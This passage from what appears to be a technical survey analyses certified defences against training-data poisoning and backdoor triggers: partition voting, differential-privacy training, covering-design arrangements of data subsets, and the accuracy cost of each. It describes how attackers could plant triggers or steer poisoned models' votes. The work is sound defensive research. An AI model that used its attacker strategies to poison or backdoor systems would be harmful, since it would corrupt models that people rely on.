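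The certificates do cover one kind of backdoor. If some clean photographs already show stop signs with stickers, an attacker could use the sticker as a trigger just by relabelling those photographs. The defender can then certify a test image of a sign with a sticker in the usual way.

The other two limitations concern the defender's models and apply whatever the attacker does. One is that the certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and real networks have finite width. If the narrowest layer has w units, the network's output very probably differs from the kernel method's by no more than a constant times ln w/√w. The constant is unknown, and the factor ln w/√w shrinks slowly, from about 0.09 at 10,000 units to 0.014 at a million. An image with a narrow margin could therefore lose its guarantee in a real network.

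Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested EnsembleCert with finite networks, using a method that tracks the range of values each weight could take if an attacker flipped some of the labels. The white-box certificates were again much better than the black-box ones. But the ranges widen with every training step and soon become too wide to prove anything. The calculation was also so slow that the test covered only a few groups, and the models had just a single linear layer on top of the image features.

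Strong regularisation can reduce accuracy, because a model that depends little on individual labels may miss real patterns. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that a low cap may not give the best clean accuracy, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed competitive in their tests.

EnsembleCert's second step could also handle attackers who alter images, if the defender knew how many altered images each model can withstand. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe calculating this number efficiently as an open problem.

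### Training on all the data with added noise

A defender can also limit each sample's influence by adding noise during training. Every model can then learn from the whole dataset, and the guarantee covers inserted images as well as flipped labels. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, which ensures that nobody can tell from a system's output whether the system used a particular person's data.

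A randomised training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one sample and any set B of possible outcomes,

P(outcome in B with one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in B with the other) + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the less any one sample can matter. (Here δ is a small probability, unrelated to the distance between distributions in the earlier discussion of the Lethal Dose Conjecture.)

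For example, suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0, and 80% of training runs produce a model that labels a certain photograph "stop". The other 20% give some other label. Each poisoned sample can multiply that share by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. After nine poisoned samples the share is at most 49%, so "stop" is still the most common answer. A tenth sample could raise it to 54%, so the certificate covers nine poisoned samples.

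*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this idea to DP-SGD, a standard private training method. Each training step has three parts.

1. Pick a small random batch of samples.
2. Work out how each sample would change the weights, and shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size.
3. Add up the changes, add random noise, and update the weights.

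The guarantee weakens with every training step, because each step reveals a little more about the data. The paper tracks this loss using the smallest possible δ for every ε instead of a single (ε, δ) pair, which gives larger certificates. It also corrects an earlier certificate for DP-SGD that was based on the false assumption that changing r samples could shift a training step no further than changing one.

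Partition voting fits the same definition if the output is the label from one of the m models, picked at random. Poisoning t samples changes at most t of the m groups, so the probability of any outcome shifts by at most t/m. This is differential privacy for t changes at once, with ε = 0 and δ = t/m. With 100 models and ten poisoned samples, each class's share of the vote can move by at most ten percentage points, so the winner is safe if it leads by more than 20 points. The certificate for disjoint groups has the same condition.

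### Noise and partitions on the same datasets

The paper compares the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with 100 groups and on MNIST with 100 to 200 groups. Both approaches start from the same network, pretrained on ImageNet. The paper reports that DP-SGD improves on earlier certificates based on differential privacy, but it does not claim that noise gives better results than partitions.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, compares DP-SGD with the partition vote. It uses the paper's CIFAR-10 settings, with eight passes over the data, and the paper's observation that random batches have almost the same effect as a larger amount of ordinary Gaussian noise. If 90% of training runs give the right label, DP-SGD can certify about 26 insertions or deletions. If 90% of 100 partition models give the right label and the rest agree on one wrong label, the vote can certify at least 39. At 99% agreement,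 both certify about 48. Above that, DP-SGD certifies more, because a vote over 100 groups can never certify more than 50.

The result therefore depends on whether noise or a lack of data makes the models disagree more. Noise also takes more compute, because the defender can only estimate how often training would produce the right label, and this requires training many models. To be 99.9% confident that at least 99% of runs would agree, the defender needs 688 runs that all agree, each on the full dataset. The partition needs 100 runs, each on a hundredth of the data.

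DP-SGD also has its own trade-off between learning and robustness. More passes over the data can make a model more accurate, but they weaken the guarantee. In the rough calculation, going from eight passes to 16 reduces the certificates by about 30%, and the defender can restore them only by adding more noise. DP-SGD uses all the data throughout, so the trade-off involves noise and computing rather than unused data.

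### Certificates for poisoned data and a triggered input together

The ordinary vote certificate compares a poisoned and a clean ensemble on the same marked sign. A joint certificate makes the stronger guarantee that a poisoned model gives the marked sign the same label that a clean model gives the unmarked one. This also protects against triggers that cause clean models to mislabel the sign, as long as the triggers are small enough.

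To get a joint certificate for both DP-SGD and partitions, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also adds noise to the test image and combines the two guarantees. If 100 partition models label noisy copies of a sign "stop" 80% of the time, the vote withstands 29 poisoned samples when the attacker cannot change the test image. The paper's formula reduces this to 14 when the attacker can also change the image by half the standard deviation of the noise.

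The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. One of the MNIST experiments allows a change of 0.2 to the test image. On the usual scale, where black is 0 and white is 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1. A visible patch such as the yellow square is therefore far outside the guarantee.

Earlier noise-based certificates also covered only tiny changes. According to *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024), one of the first could certify only 36% of MNIST against an attacker who altered up to two pixels per image. *RAB* (2020) trains an ensemble on noisy versions of the whole training set. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* notes that RAB's largest guarantee on CIFAR-10 was so small that an attacker could exceed it by altering three pixels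 across the entire training set.

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) combined partition voting with existing methods for proving that a small change to an input cannot alter a network's answer. Suppose 34 of 50 models vote "stop", and such a method proves that 30 of those votes would survive any allowed trigger. In the worst case, the other 20 models all vote "speed limit". The gap is then ten votes, so the ensemble can withstand five poisoned samples as well as the trigger. With no trigger, it can withstand 12. In tests with real backdoors, PECAN reduced the attacks' success rate by an order of magnitude compared with a range of other defences.

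Some joint certificates do not use an ensemble. *FullCert* (2024) calculates limits on how far an attacker could shift the weights of a single network during training, and then on how far a changed input could shift its output. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) tightens the limits on the weights by solving a more detailed optimisation problem. Both let the network learn from all the data, but, as with the finite networks in EnsembleCert, uncertainty about the weights builds up during training.

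*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* divides the pixels, rather than the training images, among the models. Each model trains on every image but uses only some of the pixel positions. A trigger that covers nine pixels can affect at most nine models, however bright it is and however many training images carry it. A guarantee based on the number of altered pixels suits small patches much better than one based on the total amount of change. But the guarantee assumes that the attacker can alter only a few pixel positions, so an attacker who inserts entirely new images can affect every model.

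## Whether any arrangement of subsets can beat the bound

White-box certificates and training noise limit what an attacker can do to a model. If one hostile contributor can corrupt every model trained on its data, the defender can only choose which contributors go into each subset and how to combine the outputs. Qiao and colleagues conclude that a majority vote can use at most 1/(2t + 1) of the data per model, and that any decoder needs an unmanageable number of models when data utilisation and the share of attackers are both high. Their argument for the first limit considers only disjoint groups, and their theorem for the second covers only n = t + r.

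Counting arguments settle both questions for every arrangement, provided that clean models are always right. Overlapping subsets can beat 1/(2t + 1), but by at most 50%. The number of models does grow exponentially, although far smaller codes than the published ones often exist. Arguments below without a source are elementary derivations.

### A ring of five models

A defender with five contributors can train five models, on the data from contributors {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {4,5} and {5,1}. Each contributor's data is used in two models, so one attacker can spoil two votes, and the other three still give the right label. Each model learns from 40% of the data, compared with the limit of 33% from the formula 1/(2t + 1) for t = 1. This arrangement needs no special decoder and no assumption about how the spoiled models vote.

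Larger rings do better still. A defender can arrange 101 contributors in a circle and train one model on each run of 50 neighbours. One attacker then reaches 50 of the 101 models, and each model learns from 49.5% of the data. With overlapping subsets, the defender can choose arrangements in which one attacker reaches more than a third but less than half of the models.

### The ceiling for a majority vote

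To find the limit for any number of attackers, pick the t attackers at random. A model that learns from r of the n contributors is clean if all the attackers are among the n − r that it leaves out. The probability of this is

C(n − r, t) / C(n, t) ≤ (1 − u)^t.

The first attacker misses the model with probability 1 − u. If the earlier attackers have all missed it, the next is slightly less likely to miss, because fewer of the left-out places remain.

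The same limit applies to every model, so on average at most a share (1 − u)^t of the models is clean. Some particular choice of attackers must leave no more than the average. If that share is half or less, the attackers can make all the spoiled models vote for one wrong label and at least force a tie. The vote is therefore safe only if (1 − u)^t is more than a half, which means

u < 1 − 2^(−1/t).

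For large t this is about 0.69/t. Giving some models more weight in the vote does not raise the bound, because the same average applies to the weights.

| Attackers (t) | Disjoint groups, 1/(2t + 1) | Ceiling for any arrangement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 20.0% | 29.3% | 1.46 |
| 5 | 9.1% | 12.9% | 1.42 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.69% | 1.39 |

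With one attacker, the whole gain comes from rounding, because the defender needs slightly more than two groups' worth of votes and disjoint groups come only in whole numbers. With many attackers, nearly all the gain comes from models trained on data from more than one attacker, since the second attacker corrupts no additional vote. The certificate for Finite Aggregation misses this part of the gain because it counts such a model twice.

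Training a model on every possible subset of t contributors reaches the bound, since every choice of attackers then leaves exactly the average share of models clean. Cao and colleagues used this arrangement in their 2021 defence for federated learning. Their certificate has the same form as the one for bagging, and if all clean models agree, it reduces to C(n − r, t)/C(n, t) > 1/2, which is the condition above. They also prove that no larger certificate is possible for this arrangement without assumptions about the training method. In their experiment, with 1,000 participants and ten per model, the bound is 66 attackers, whereas a hundred disjoint groups of ten could withstand at most 49.

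### Reaching the ceiling with fewer models

Training a model on every subset is rarely possible, but a well-chosen few can do just as well. With 16 contributors and two attackers, we can choose 20 subsets of four contributors so that every pair appears together in exactly one subset. This is a Steiner system, a collection of equal-sized subsets in which every group of a given size (here two) lies in exactly one subset. In *New constructions for covering designs*, Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik (1995) obtain such systems from finite geometry, where the points correspond to contributors and the lines to subsets.

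Each contributor appears in five of the 20 subsets. Two attackers share one subset, so their data enters 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 models and leaves 11 clean. Each model is trained on 25% of the data, compared with at most 20% for disjoint groups. Training a model on each of the 1,820 possible subsets of four contributors would leave the same share of models clean.

Random subsets also approach the ceiling on contributors per model, but slowly as the number of models grows. With 100 contributors and five attackers, the ceiling is 12, and 11 disjoint groups give each model at least nine. About 27,500 random subsets of 12 are enough to have a 99% chance of keeping a clean majority against all 75 million possible sets of attackers, according to a standard bound on chance fluctuations (Hoeffding's inequality). This uses 2,500 times as many models as the disjoint groups do.

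In federated learning, overlap also gives contributors more work, because their own devices do part of the training. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) offers two versions of one defence, one with random overlapping groups of devices and one with disjoint groups. Each device helps train one model in the disjoint version. With m random groups that each contain a fraction u of the devices, it helps train um models on average, or five if there are 500 groups of ten among 1,000 devices. The disjoint version with 500 groups certified 81% of MNIST test images against 100 hostile devices out of 1,000. Each of its models learned from about two devices. Against that many hostile devices, no arrangement with a majority vote could guarantee a majority of clean models if each model learned from more than six devices.

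### Any decoder needs a covering design

A decoder does not need a clean majority, but it does need at least one clean model whichever t contributors are hostile. Random attackers leave at most m(1 − u)^t clean models on average. If every choice of attackers has to leave at least one, then

m ≥ C(n, t) / C(n − r, t) ≥ (1 − u)^(−t).

With ten attackers and half of the data per model, that is at least 1,024 models, whatever the arrangement and the decoder.

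Mathematicians have long studied how close an arrangement can come to this minimum. A covering design is a collection of equal-sized subsets, called blocks, such that every group of t elements lies inside at least one block. For the defender, a block is the set of contributors that a model leaves out, and a group of t is a possible set of attackers. The minimum number of models needed to detect an attack is therefore the number of blocks in the smallest covering design with blocks of size n − r.

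In these terms, Qiao and colleagues' theorem applies only to blocks with exactly t elements, each of which contains a single possible set of attackers. Larger blocks contain many possible sets, so a good arrangement can reduce the number of models needed. Repeating columns, which Qiao and colleagues use for larger n, is also a standard way to build covering designs, but it often gives more blocks than necessary.

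Gordon and Stinson's *Coverings* lists the exact minimum number of models for two attackers, for data utilisation up to about 69%. With a few exceptions, the defender needs six models to give each model half of the data, seven for 57%, nine for 60% and 12 for two-thirds. Repeating columns takes six, 10, 10 and 15 models respectively.

### Eight contributors on a cube

Suppose three of eight contributors are hostile, and each model is trained on data from four of the eight. Qiao and colleagues' method produces 35 models, but 14 are enough.

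Suppose eight contributors are placed at the corners of a cube, and each model trains on the data from four of them. Six models use the corners of the six faces. Six more use the corners of the rectangles that cut diagonally through the cube, each containing two opposite edges. The last two use the two sets of four corners in which no two share an edge. Any three corners belong to exactly one of these 14 sets, and the four corners outside that set form another of the 14. If at most three contributors are malicious, at least one model is therefore trained only on clean data.

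This arrangement is also a correction code under Qiao and colleagues' assumptions about backdoors. Correction fails only if two groups of contributors could reach exactly opposite sets of models, which can't happen here because any two contributors have a model in common.

No arrangement manages with fewer than 14, by an argument of Schönheim's that Gordon and colleagues use. It builds up from smaller cases:

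1. With six contributors, of whom each model leaves out two, protection against one attacker takes three models, because every contributor must be left out at least once.
2. Add a seventh contributor and a second attacker, and let each model leave out three. If a given contributor is hostile, only the models that leave it out can be clean, and they have to deal with the other attacker among the remaining six. By the previous step there must be at least three of them. That makes 7 × 3 = 21 omissions, and at three per model they take seven models.
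3. With eight contributors and three attackers, at least seven models must leave out each contributor. That makes 56 omissions, and at four per model they take 14 models.

When models learn from half of the data, each extra attacker at least doubles the minimum in this way.

One of the codes in Qiao and colleagues' experiments was also larger than necessary. It used 15 models to protect 12 users against four attackers, with four users per model. Gordon and colleagues' tables give 12 models as the minimum for detection, and adding one model trained on everyone's data would turn a 12-model detection design into a 13-model correction code. The six-model code for two attackers was already optimal.

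### How far better designs can go

The cube is the smallest useful member of a family. In the version for ten attackers, each of 1,024 contributors has a different ten-digit binary string. Each non-empty set of digit positions defines two models, one trained on the contributors whose digits in those positions have an even sum and the other on those whose sum is odd. There are 1,023 such sets, so this makes 2,046 models, each trained on half of the contributors.

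However the ten attackers are placed, some choice of positions puts them all on the same side, so the model trained on the other side is clean. Such a choice must give the other nine attackers the same parity (even or odd) as the first. This condition gives nine linear equations in ten unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with each unknown representing whether a position is included. Such a system always has a solution other than all zeros. The design is a special case of a finite-geometry construction that Gordon and colleagues describe, and they state that it is optimal.

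The table compares designs in which each model learns from half of the data, for numbers of contributors that divide evenly.

| Attackers (t) | Fewest models possible | Repeated columns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 20 |
| 5 | 62 | 252 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 184,756 |
| 20 | about 2.1 million | about 138 billion |

Each extra attacker multiplies the number of models needed by nearly four with repeated columns, but only by two with the best designs. The best designs therefore need roughly the square root of the number of models that repeated columns need. This is far fewer, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of attackers.

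These optimal designs need at least 2^t contributors, about a million for 20 attackers. For smaller groups, Gordon and colleagues quote a bound by Erdős and Spencer, which shows that some design needs at most 1 + ln C(n − r, t) times as many models as the averaging minimum of C(n, t)/C(n − r, t). Such a design can be built by drawing random subsets until only a few possible sets of attackers would leave no clean model, then adding one model for each of those sets.

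With 100 contributors, ten attackers and half of the data per model, the minimum number of models is between 2,644, which comes from Schönheim's argument, and about 40,500. With 200 contributors and 20 attackers, it is between 3 million and 147 million. Qiao and colleagues' recipe uses 138 billion models in the second case, so at least 99.9% of them are unnecessary. But even 3 million models are probably too many for a defender to train.

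Their conclusion about scale therefore holds for every arrangement, as Steinke and Steinke's bounds also imply. If the number of attackers grows in proportion to n while data utilisation stays fixed, (1 − u)^(−t) grows exponentially with n.

Better designs are more useful when each model sees only a small share of the data. The recipe needed 176,851 models to withstand 100 poisoned samples at a data utilisation of 2.9%. For a training set of 50,000 samples, the Erdős–Spencer bound guarantees that a design with about 13,800 models exists, and the averaging argument rules out only designs with fewer than 20 models.

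For a few dozen contributors, a defender may be able to look up a design. The *La Jolla Coverings Repository* (2026) holds the best known designs, collected over 30 years, for fewer than 100 elements, blocks of up to 25 and t up to eight. Many entries in Gordon and colleagues' original tables came from a simple greedy method, which keeps adding the block that covers the most uncovered groups. Exact minimums are harder to find. For t = 8, the best designs in those tables used up to 3.72 times as many blocks as the best lower bound. Small changes in n also matter. With three attackers and half of the data per model, 14 models are enough for eight or 16 contributors. The tables also gave 14 for 14 contributors, but the later *Errata* corrects this to 15 and attributes the error to an apparent programming bug.

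### Attackers who choose every vote

So far the decoder has relied on all spoiled models giving the same wrong label. Attackers who know the arrangement might instead make some of the spoiled models vote correctly, so that honest contributors look suspicious. Suppose they can make each spoiled model output anything they like.

Let A and B be two sets of t contributors such that every model trains on data from at least one contributor in A or B. In the first case, the right label is "stop" and the contributors in A are hostile. In the second, the right label is "speed limit" and the contributors in B are hostile.

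- Models that only A reaches can vote "speed limit" in both cases. In the first, A makes them do so, and in the second they are clean and correct.
- Models that only B reaches can vote "stop" in both cases, for the same reason with the roles reversed.
- Models that both reach are spoiled either way, so they can give the same output in both cases.

The outputs are identical, so a decoder that uses only them must be wrong in one of the cases. To prevent this for every choice of A and B, the defender always needs at least one model trained without data from any of the 2t contributors.

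This condition is also sufficient. The decoder can look for a label and a set of at most t contributors such that every model trained without data from that set outputs that label. The true label meets this requirement when the set is the actual attackers. No second label can meet it with another set, because some model was trained without data from either set and would have to output both labels.

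Withstanding t attackers of this kind therefore takes exactly as many models as detecting 2t ordinary ones. The averaging bound becomes (1 − u)^(−2t), the square of the original. With five attackers and each model trained on half of the data, it rises from 32 to 1,024. The number of models needed also rises noticeably in small systems. With nine contributors and two-thirds of the data per model, three models can stop one attacker whose backdoor behaves as Qiao and colleagues assume, but the defender needs 12 if the attacker can choose every vote.

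A decoder can still use more data than a majority vote. With a decoder, the 2,046 models built from ten-digit strings can each train on half of the data and withstand five attackers who control the vote of every model trained on their data. A majority vote that withstands five attackers can give each model at most 12.9% of the data. But five attackers may leave only 63 of the 2,046 models clean, so the decoder has to rely on those 63 and disregard the other 1,983. Finding the clean models can also be slow, because there are about nine trillion ways to choose five suspects from 1,024 contributors.

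### When clean models can be wrong

These results assume that a model with no attacker in its subset always gives the right label. With the decoder above, a single mistake among the 63 clean models makes the true label fail the test. A majority vote tolerates some mistakes, but it still needs models that have learned enough to answer correctly.

Suppose that only c of the honest contributors hold samples that show the right label for a particular image. A clean model whose subset includes none of these decisive contributors has to guess. In the worst case it guesses the attackers' label. When there are many contributors, the average share of models that are both clean and informed is about

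(1 − u)^t × (1 − (1 − u)^c).

As models learn from more data, the first factor falls and the second rises. The table shows the result for ten attackers and 40 decisive contributors.

| Data utilisation (u) | Clean models | Clean models with a decisive contributor | Models that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 33.1% | 29.9% |
| 3% | 73.7% | 70.4% | 51.9% |
| 4% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 53.5% |
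| 6% | 53.9% | 91.6% | 49.3% |

The vote is safe only when u is between about 2.6% and 5.7%. Below that range, too many clean models contain no decisive contributor, and above it, too many models contain an attacker. With 30 decisive contributors instead of 40, no value of u gives a majority. In general, the vote can be safe only if c is more than about 3.4 times t. Rearranging the subsets can't change this, since the averaging argument applies to the attackers and the decisive contributors together.

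The worst-case assumption about guessing is pessimistic. If uninformed models spread their guesses across many labels, the defender could train one model per contributor, and the c correct votes would beat the t wrong ones whenever t is less than c.

Beyond that point, no arrangement of subsets and no decoder can help. An attacker with c accounts can submit the same samples as the decisive contributors but with a rival label, so that the data support both labels equally. In bijection uncovering, with k kinds of object and one sample per contributor, c is about N/k. This is on the order of N/s, the limit in the Lethal Dose Conjecture.

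## How much accuracy is lost when each model sees less data

A majority vote can withstand many attackers only if each model sees a small share of the data, however the defender arranges the subsets. The counting arguments behind that limit are mostly based on the assumption that clean models are always right, but models trained on little data make mistakes. The loss of accuracy varies widely between tasks. Dividing a large collection of photographs into three groups lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points, while a vote over handwritten digits is still about 96% accurate with 1,200 groups.

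### Photographs in a thousand classes

Wang and Feizi measured the loss of accuracy on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The training set has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared one network trained on all the photographs with votes over three to 16 models, each trained on a separate group of photographs. Top-1 accuracy is how often the first guess is right, and top-100 accuracy is how often the right class is among the 100 best guesses. In a top-100 vote, each model votes for its 100 best guesses.

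| Groups | Photographs per model | Top-1, vote | Top-1, average member | Top-100, vote | Top-100, average member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,167 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 97.03% | 97.03% |
| 3 | about 427,000 | 35.92% | 32.88% | 92.70% | 90.92% |
| 4 | about 320,000 | 32.06% | 24.02% | 91.95% | 85.71% |
| 7 | about 183,000 | 25.96% | 18.56% | 88.72% | 81.20% |
| 9 | about 142,000 | 23.57% | 15.40% | 86.85% | 77.33% |
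| 16 | about 80,000 | 18.29% | 10.93% | 83.17% | 72.27% |

Using three groups protects against at most one poisoned photograph and lowers top-1 accuracy by 16.6 points. Using sixteen groups protects against at most eight poisoned photographs, but the vote is correct for fewer than one photograph in five.

Wang and Feizi treat top-100 classification as an easier task, and conclude that partition voting may be practical on large datasets when the classes are coarse. Top-100 accuracy does fall by fewer percentage points than top-1 accuracy, but the top-100 error rate rises from 3.0% to 16.8%, nearly six times as high, while the top-1 error rate less than doubles.

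The partition models were also narrower than the single network. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each layer by the square root of the number of groups. The computing a network needs grows roughly with the square of its width, so the whole ensemble needs about as much as one wide network. In practice, the 16 networks took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network, but they took nearly six times as long to classify the validation images.

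The narrower layers probably explain little of the loss. With four groups, the networks were half as wide as the single network, and a network of that width trained on all the data reached 50.72%, only 1.8 points lower than the full-width one. With 16 groups, they were a quarter as wide, and the comparison on the full dataset did not include that width. Each network made 20 passes over its photographs, so one with a sixteenth of the data had about a sixteenth as many training steps. Longer training might have recovered some of the accuracy.

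### Smaller datasets and finer divisions

Levine and Feizi divided smaller datasets into many more groups, as did Wang and colleagues. In the table, the rows for 1,000 and 3,000 groups come from Levine and Feizi. The other rows are for the ordinary partitions that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline for Finite Aggregation.

| Dataset | Groups | Images per model | Vote | Average member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
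| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.75% | 76.92% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.15% | 56.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.84% | 35.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | 23.20% |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 88.80% | 74.47% |
| GTSRB | 100 | about 390 | 55.56% | 34.71% |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are similar in size and both have ten classes. Training a separate model on 50 images from each, about five per class, gives 77% accuracy on MNIST's digits but only 23% on CIFAR-10's photographs. Dataset size is therefore a poor guide to how finely a defender can divide the data.

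Accuracy can also fall suddenly. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, it fell by 33 percentage points when the number of groups rose from 50 to 100. On CIFAR-10, it fell by less than half as much when each model's share of the data shrank to a fifth of its previous size.

The table doesn't give the accuracy of the same network trained on a whole dataset. The ordinary network that Suya and colleagues cite reached 95% on CIFAR-10, so accuracy on that dataset probably falls by more than 20 percentage points even with 50 groups.

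### Why voting recovers only part of the loss

A vote corrects one model's mistake only if the other models don't share it. If each of the 50 CIFAR-10 models had an independent 56% chance of being right about any image, and the wrong votes were spread evenly over the other nine classes, the right label would win almost every time. In the experiment it won 70% of the time, because the models tend to be right and wrong about the same images.

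Two imaginary ensembles show the difference. In both, the average model is right half the time. In the first, half of the models label each image correctly and the rest split their votes among many wrong labels, so the ensemble is always right. In the second, 90% of the models are right about each image in the easy half, but only 10% are right about each image in the hard half. Most of the others agree on the same wrong label for a hard image, so the ensemble is right only half the time.

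Models trained on separate subsets often make the same mistakes because they lack the same examples. If CIFAR-10 contained 20 photographs of cats seen from behind, about 33 of the 50 models would receive none of them and might all misclassify such cats as dogs. A single model trained on the whole dataset would learn from all 20. Levine and Feizi make the errors somewhat less alike by training each model with its own random seed, fixed in advance.

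On ImageNet, voting adds three to eight points of top-1 accuracy. The gain is smallest with three groups, probably because three models often predict three different classes out of 1,000, and the tie rule then picks one arbitrarily.

### How many groups a defender can afford

Wang and Feizi found that voting adds little when the ensemble is accurate, which suggests that an accurate ensemble needs fairly accurate members. They therefore estimate the ensemble's accuracy from that of a single member. The defender chooses a target accuracy, finds the number of samples s that one model needs to come close to it, and divides the N available samples by s. They call the result the data-to-complexity ratio, and it is roughly the number of groups the defender can use at that accuracy. In the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the same N/s limits how many poisoned samples any defence can tolerate. Finding s takes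 little compute because the defender only has to train single models on small fractions of the data, and one of the 16 ImageNet networks took about 12 minutes to train.

Wang and Feizi describe the estimate as pessimistic, and the measurements confirm this. For a target top-100 accuracy of 85% on ImageNet, the rule allows four groups or slightly more, because a member trained on a quarter of the data just reaches the target and one trained on a seventh does not. The vote stays above 85% with nine groups. For a target of 55% on CIFAR-10, the rule allows about 50 groups, but the vote reaches the target with 250. The error is larger still on MNIST, where a vote over 1,200 groups is nearly 96% accurate with members that score 77%.

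The rule is more useful for judging whether extra groups will improve robustness, because inaccurate models narrow the gap in votes. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 was smaller with 250 groups than with 50 for this reason. On MNIST, going from 1,200 groups to 3,000 raised the median certificate by only 14%, from 448 to 509, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

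A defender can also use fewer groups, and so give each model more data, if each model can withstand several poisoned labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* found that such ensembles can do well with few groups. Otherwise, using more groups without losing too much accuracy requires reducing s.

### Getting more out of each image

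In their paper on the Lethal Dose Conjecture, Wang and colleagues reduced s with data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of each image, such as rotated or recoloured ones. They used AutoAugment, a set of ready-made recipes for these alterations. Models trained this way matched the accuracy of the earlier models with half as many images on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as many on GTSRB.

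The researchers then increased the number of groups until the models were about as accurate as before. At similar certified accuracy, the new ensembles tolerated about twice as many poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB. Each model is trained on even less data than before, so the limit of 1/(2t + 1) still applies, but training on a small share of the data now reduces accuracy less.

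Augmentation may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the new models also trained for longer. They made 600 passes over the data on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on GTSRB, compared with 200 for the earlier models, and they processed 16 images at a time instead of 128. For the same number of images, their weights were updated 24 times as many times on CIFAR-10 and 40 times as many on GTSRB. The defender benefits either way, but may need less data partly because the models use more computation.

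Augmentation requires little extra trust, because each model alters only the images in its own group and the models share only the augmentation recipe. AutoAugment's recipe for CIFAR-10 came from a search that used CIFAR-10 itself, so poison in that dataset could in principle affect every model through the recipe. A defender can avoid this by using a recipe developed on a different dataset. The ImageNet recipe also roughly doubled robustness on CIFAR-10, and the recipe used for traffic signs came from a dataset of house numbers.

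### Features learned from unlabelled images

An image classifier needs most of its data to learn useful visual features, and much less to learn which label goes with them. Levine and Feizi's defence against label flipping therefore learns the features once, from all the images, ignoring their labels. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB they used SimCLR, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair. Each group's model is then only a linear classifier, trained on these features with that group's labels.

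| Dataset | Groups | Vote | Average member |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 90.89% | 89.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 90.33% | 86.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.02% | 75.83% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 97.09% | 96.35% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 96.76% | 94.96% |
| GTSRB | 400 | 95.80% | 83.60% |

Going from 50 groups to 1,000 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by less than two points when the models shared features, compared with about 26 points when they didn't. The sudden drop on GTSRB also disappeared with shared features. On MNIST, where good features are easy to learn, sharing them made almost no difference. With 1,200 groups, the vote's accuracy was 95.62% with shared features and 95.85% without.

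In return, the defender has to trust every image, because all the models share one feature extractor. Learning the features from a separate collection of images would remove this weakness only if the attacker could not tamper with that collection.

### Guessed labels for linked items

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* uses pseudo-labels that need no feature extractor trained on a large dataset. One of its datasets, Cora-ML, is a citation network of 2,810 items in seven classes, and 843 of the items have labels for training. A standard graph network trained on all these labels reaches 78.77% accuracy. With the data split into 80 groups, each model has about ten labels, and the vote's accuracy is about 40%.

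The method first passes each group's labels along the links. This step, label propagation, gives every item a score for each class and repeatedly updates the scores:

new scores = 0.9 × (weighted sum of the neighbours' scores) + 0.1 × (the known labels).

Once the scores settle, the method assigns each class as a pseudo-label to its 50 highest-scoring items. It then trains a network to add more pseudo-labels. Propagating first generally worked best, because a network learns little from ten labels and propagation requires no training. Ten pseudo-labels per class were too few to train the next network well, and with 600 or more, too many were wrong.

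Together, the two steps typically restored the vote's accuracy to between 70% and 80%, close to the accuracy without dividing the data. With 80 groups, the vote can be certified against at most 40 flipped labels, about 5% of the training labels.

This certificate requires the defender to trust both the contents of the items and the links between them. The method also depends on linked items usually belonging to the same class, because propagation spreads wrong labels when links mostly join different classes.

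If the attacker can change the links, the defender divides the links among the models and adds artificial ones between items that probably share a class. A model that ignores links is a useful comparison because poisoned links cannot affect it. On Cora-ML, such a model scores 74.02%, and a vote without artificial links falls below that once the defender uses more than about 30 groups. On CiteSeer, another citation dataset, the model without links scores 70.35%, while the standard graph network scores 67.46% even with all the links, so a defender there could leave them out.

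Attacks on both labels and links remain difficult to defend against. On the smaller datasets, the method could use only about ten groups, and it certified hardly any predictions against even one change.

### Pretrained models

A pretrained model can reduce the data needed for a new task to a few examples. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, start from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to represent pictures and text in the same space. Their method, LeFCert, classifies images into five classes using ten labelled examples per class.

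1. Measure the distance from the test image to each of the class's ten examples.
2. Discard the four largest and four smallest distances, and add up the remaining two.
3. Add the distance from the test image to the name of the class, weighted by how far the examples lie from that name (after discarding extremes in the same way).

The method predicts the class with the lowest score. If an attacker replaces three of a class's ten examples, the sorted distances can shift by at most three places, so the two middle distances stay between the second and ninth values of the original list, which limits how much the score can change. The method certifies a prediction if no division of the poisoned examples among the classes could change it.

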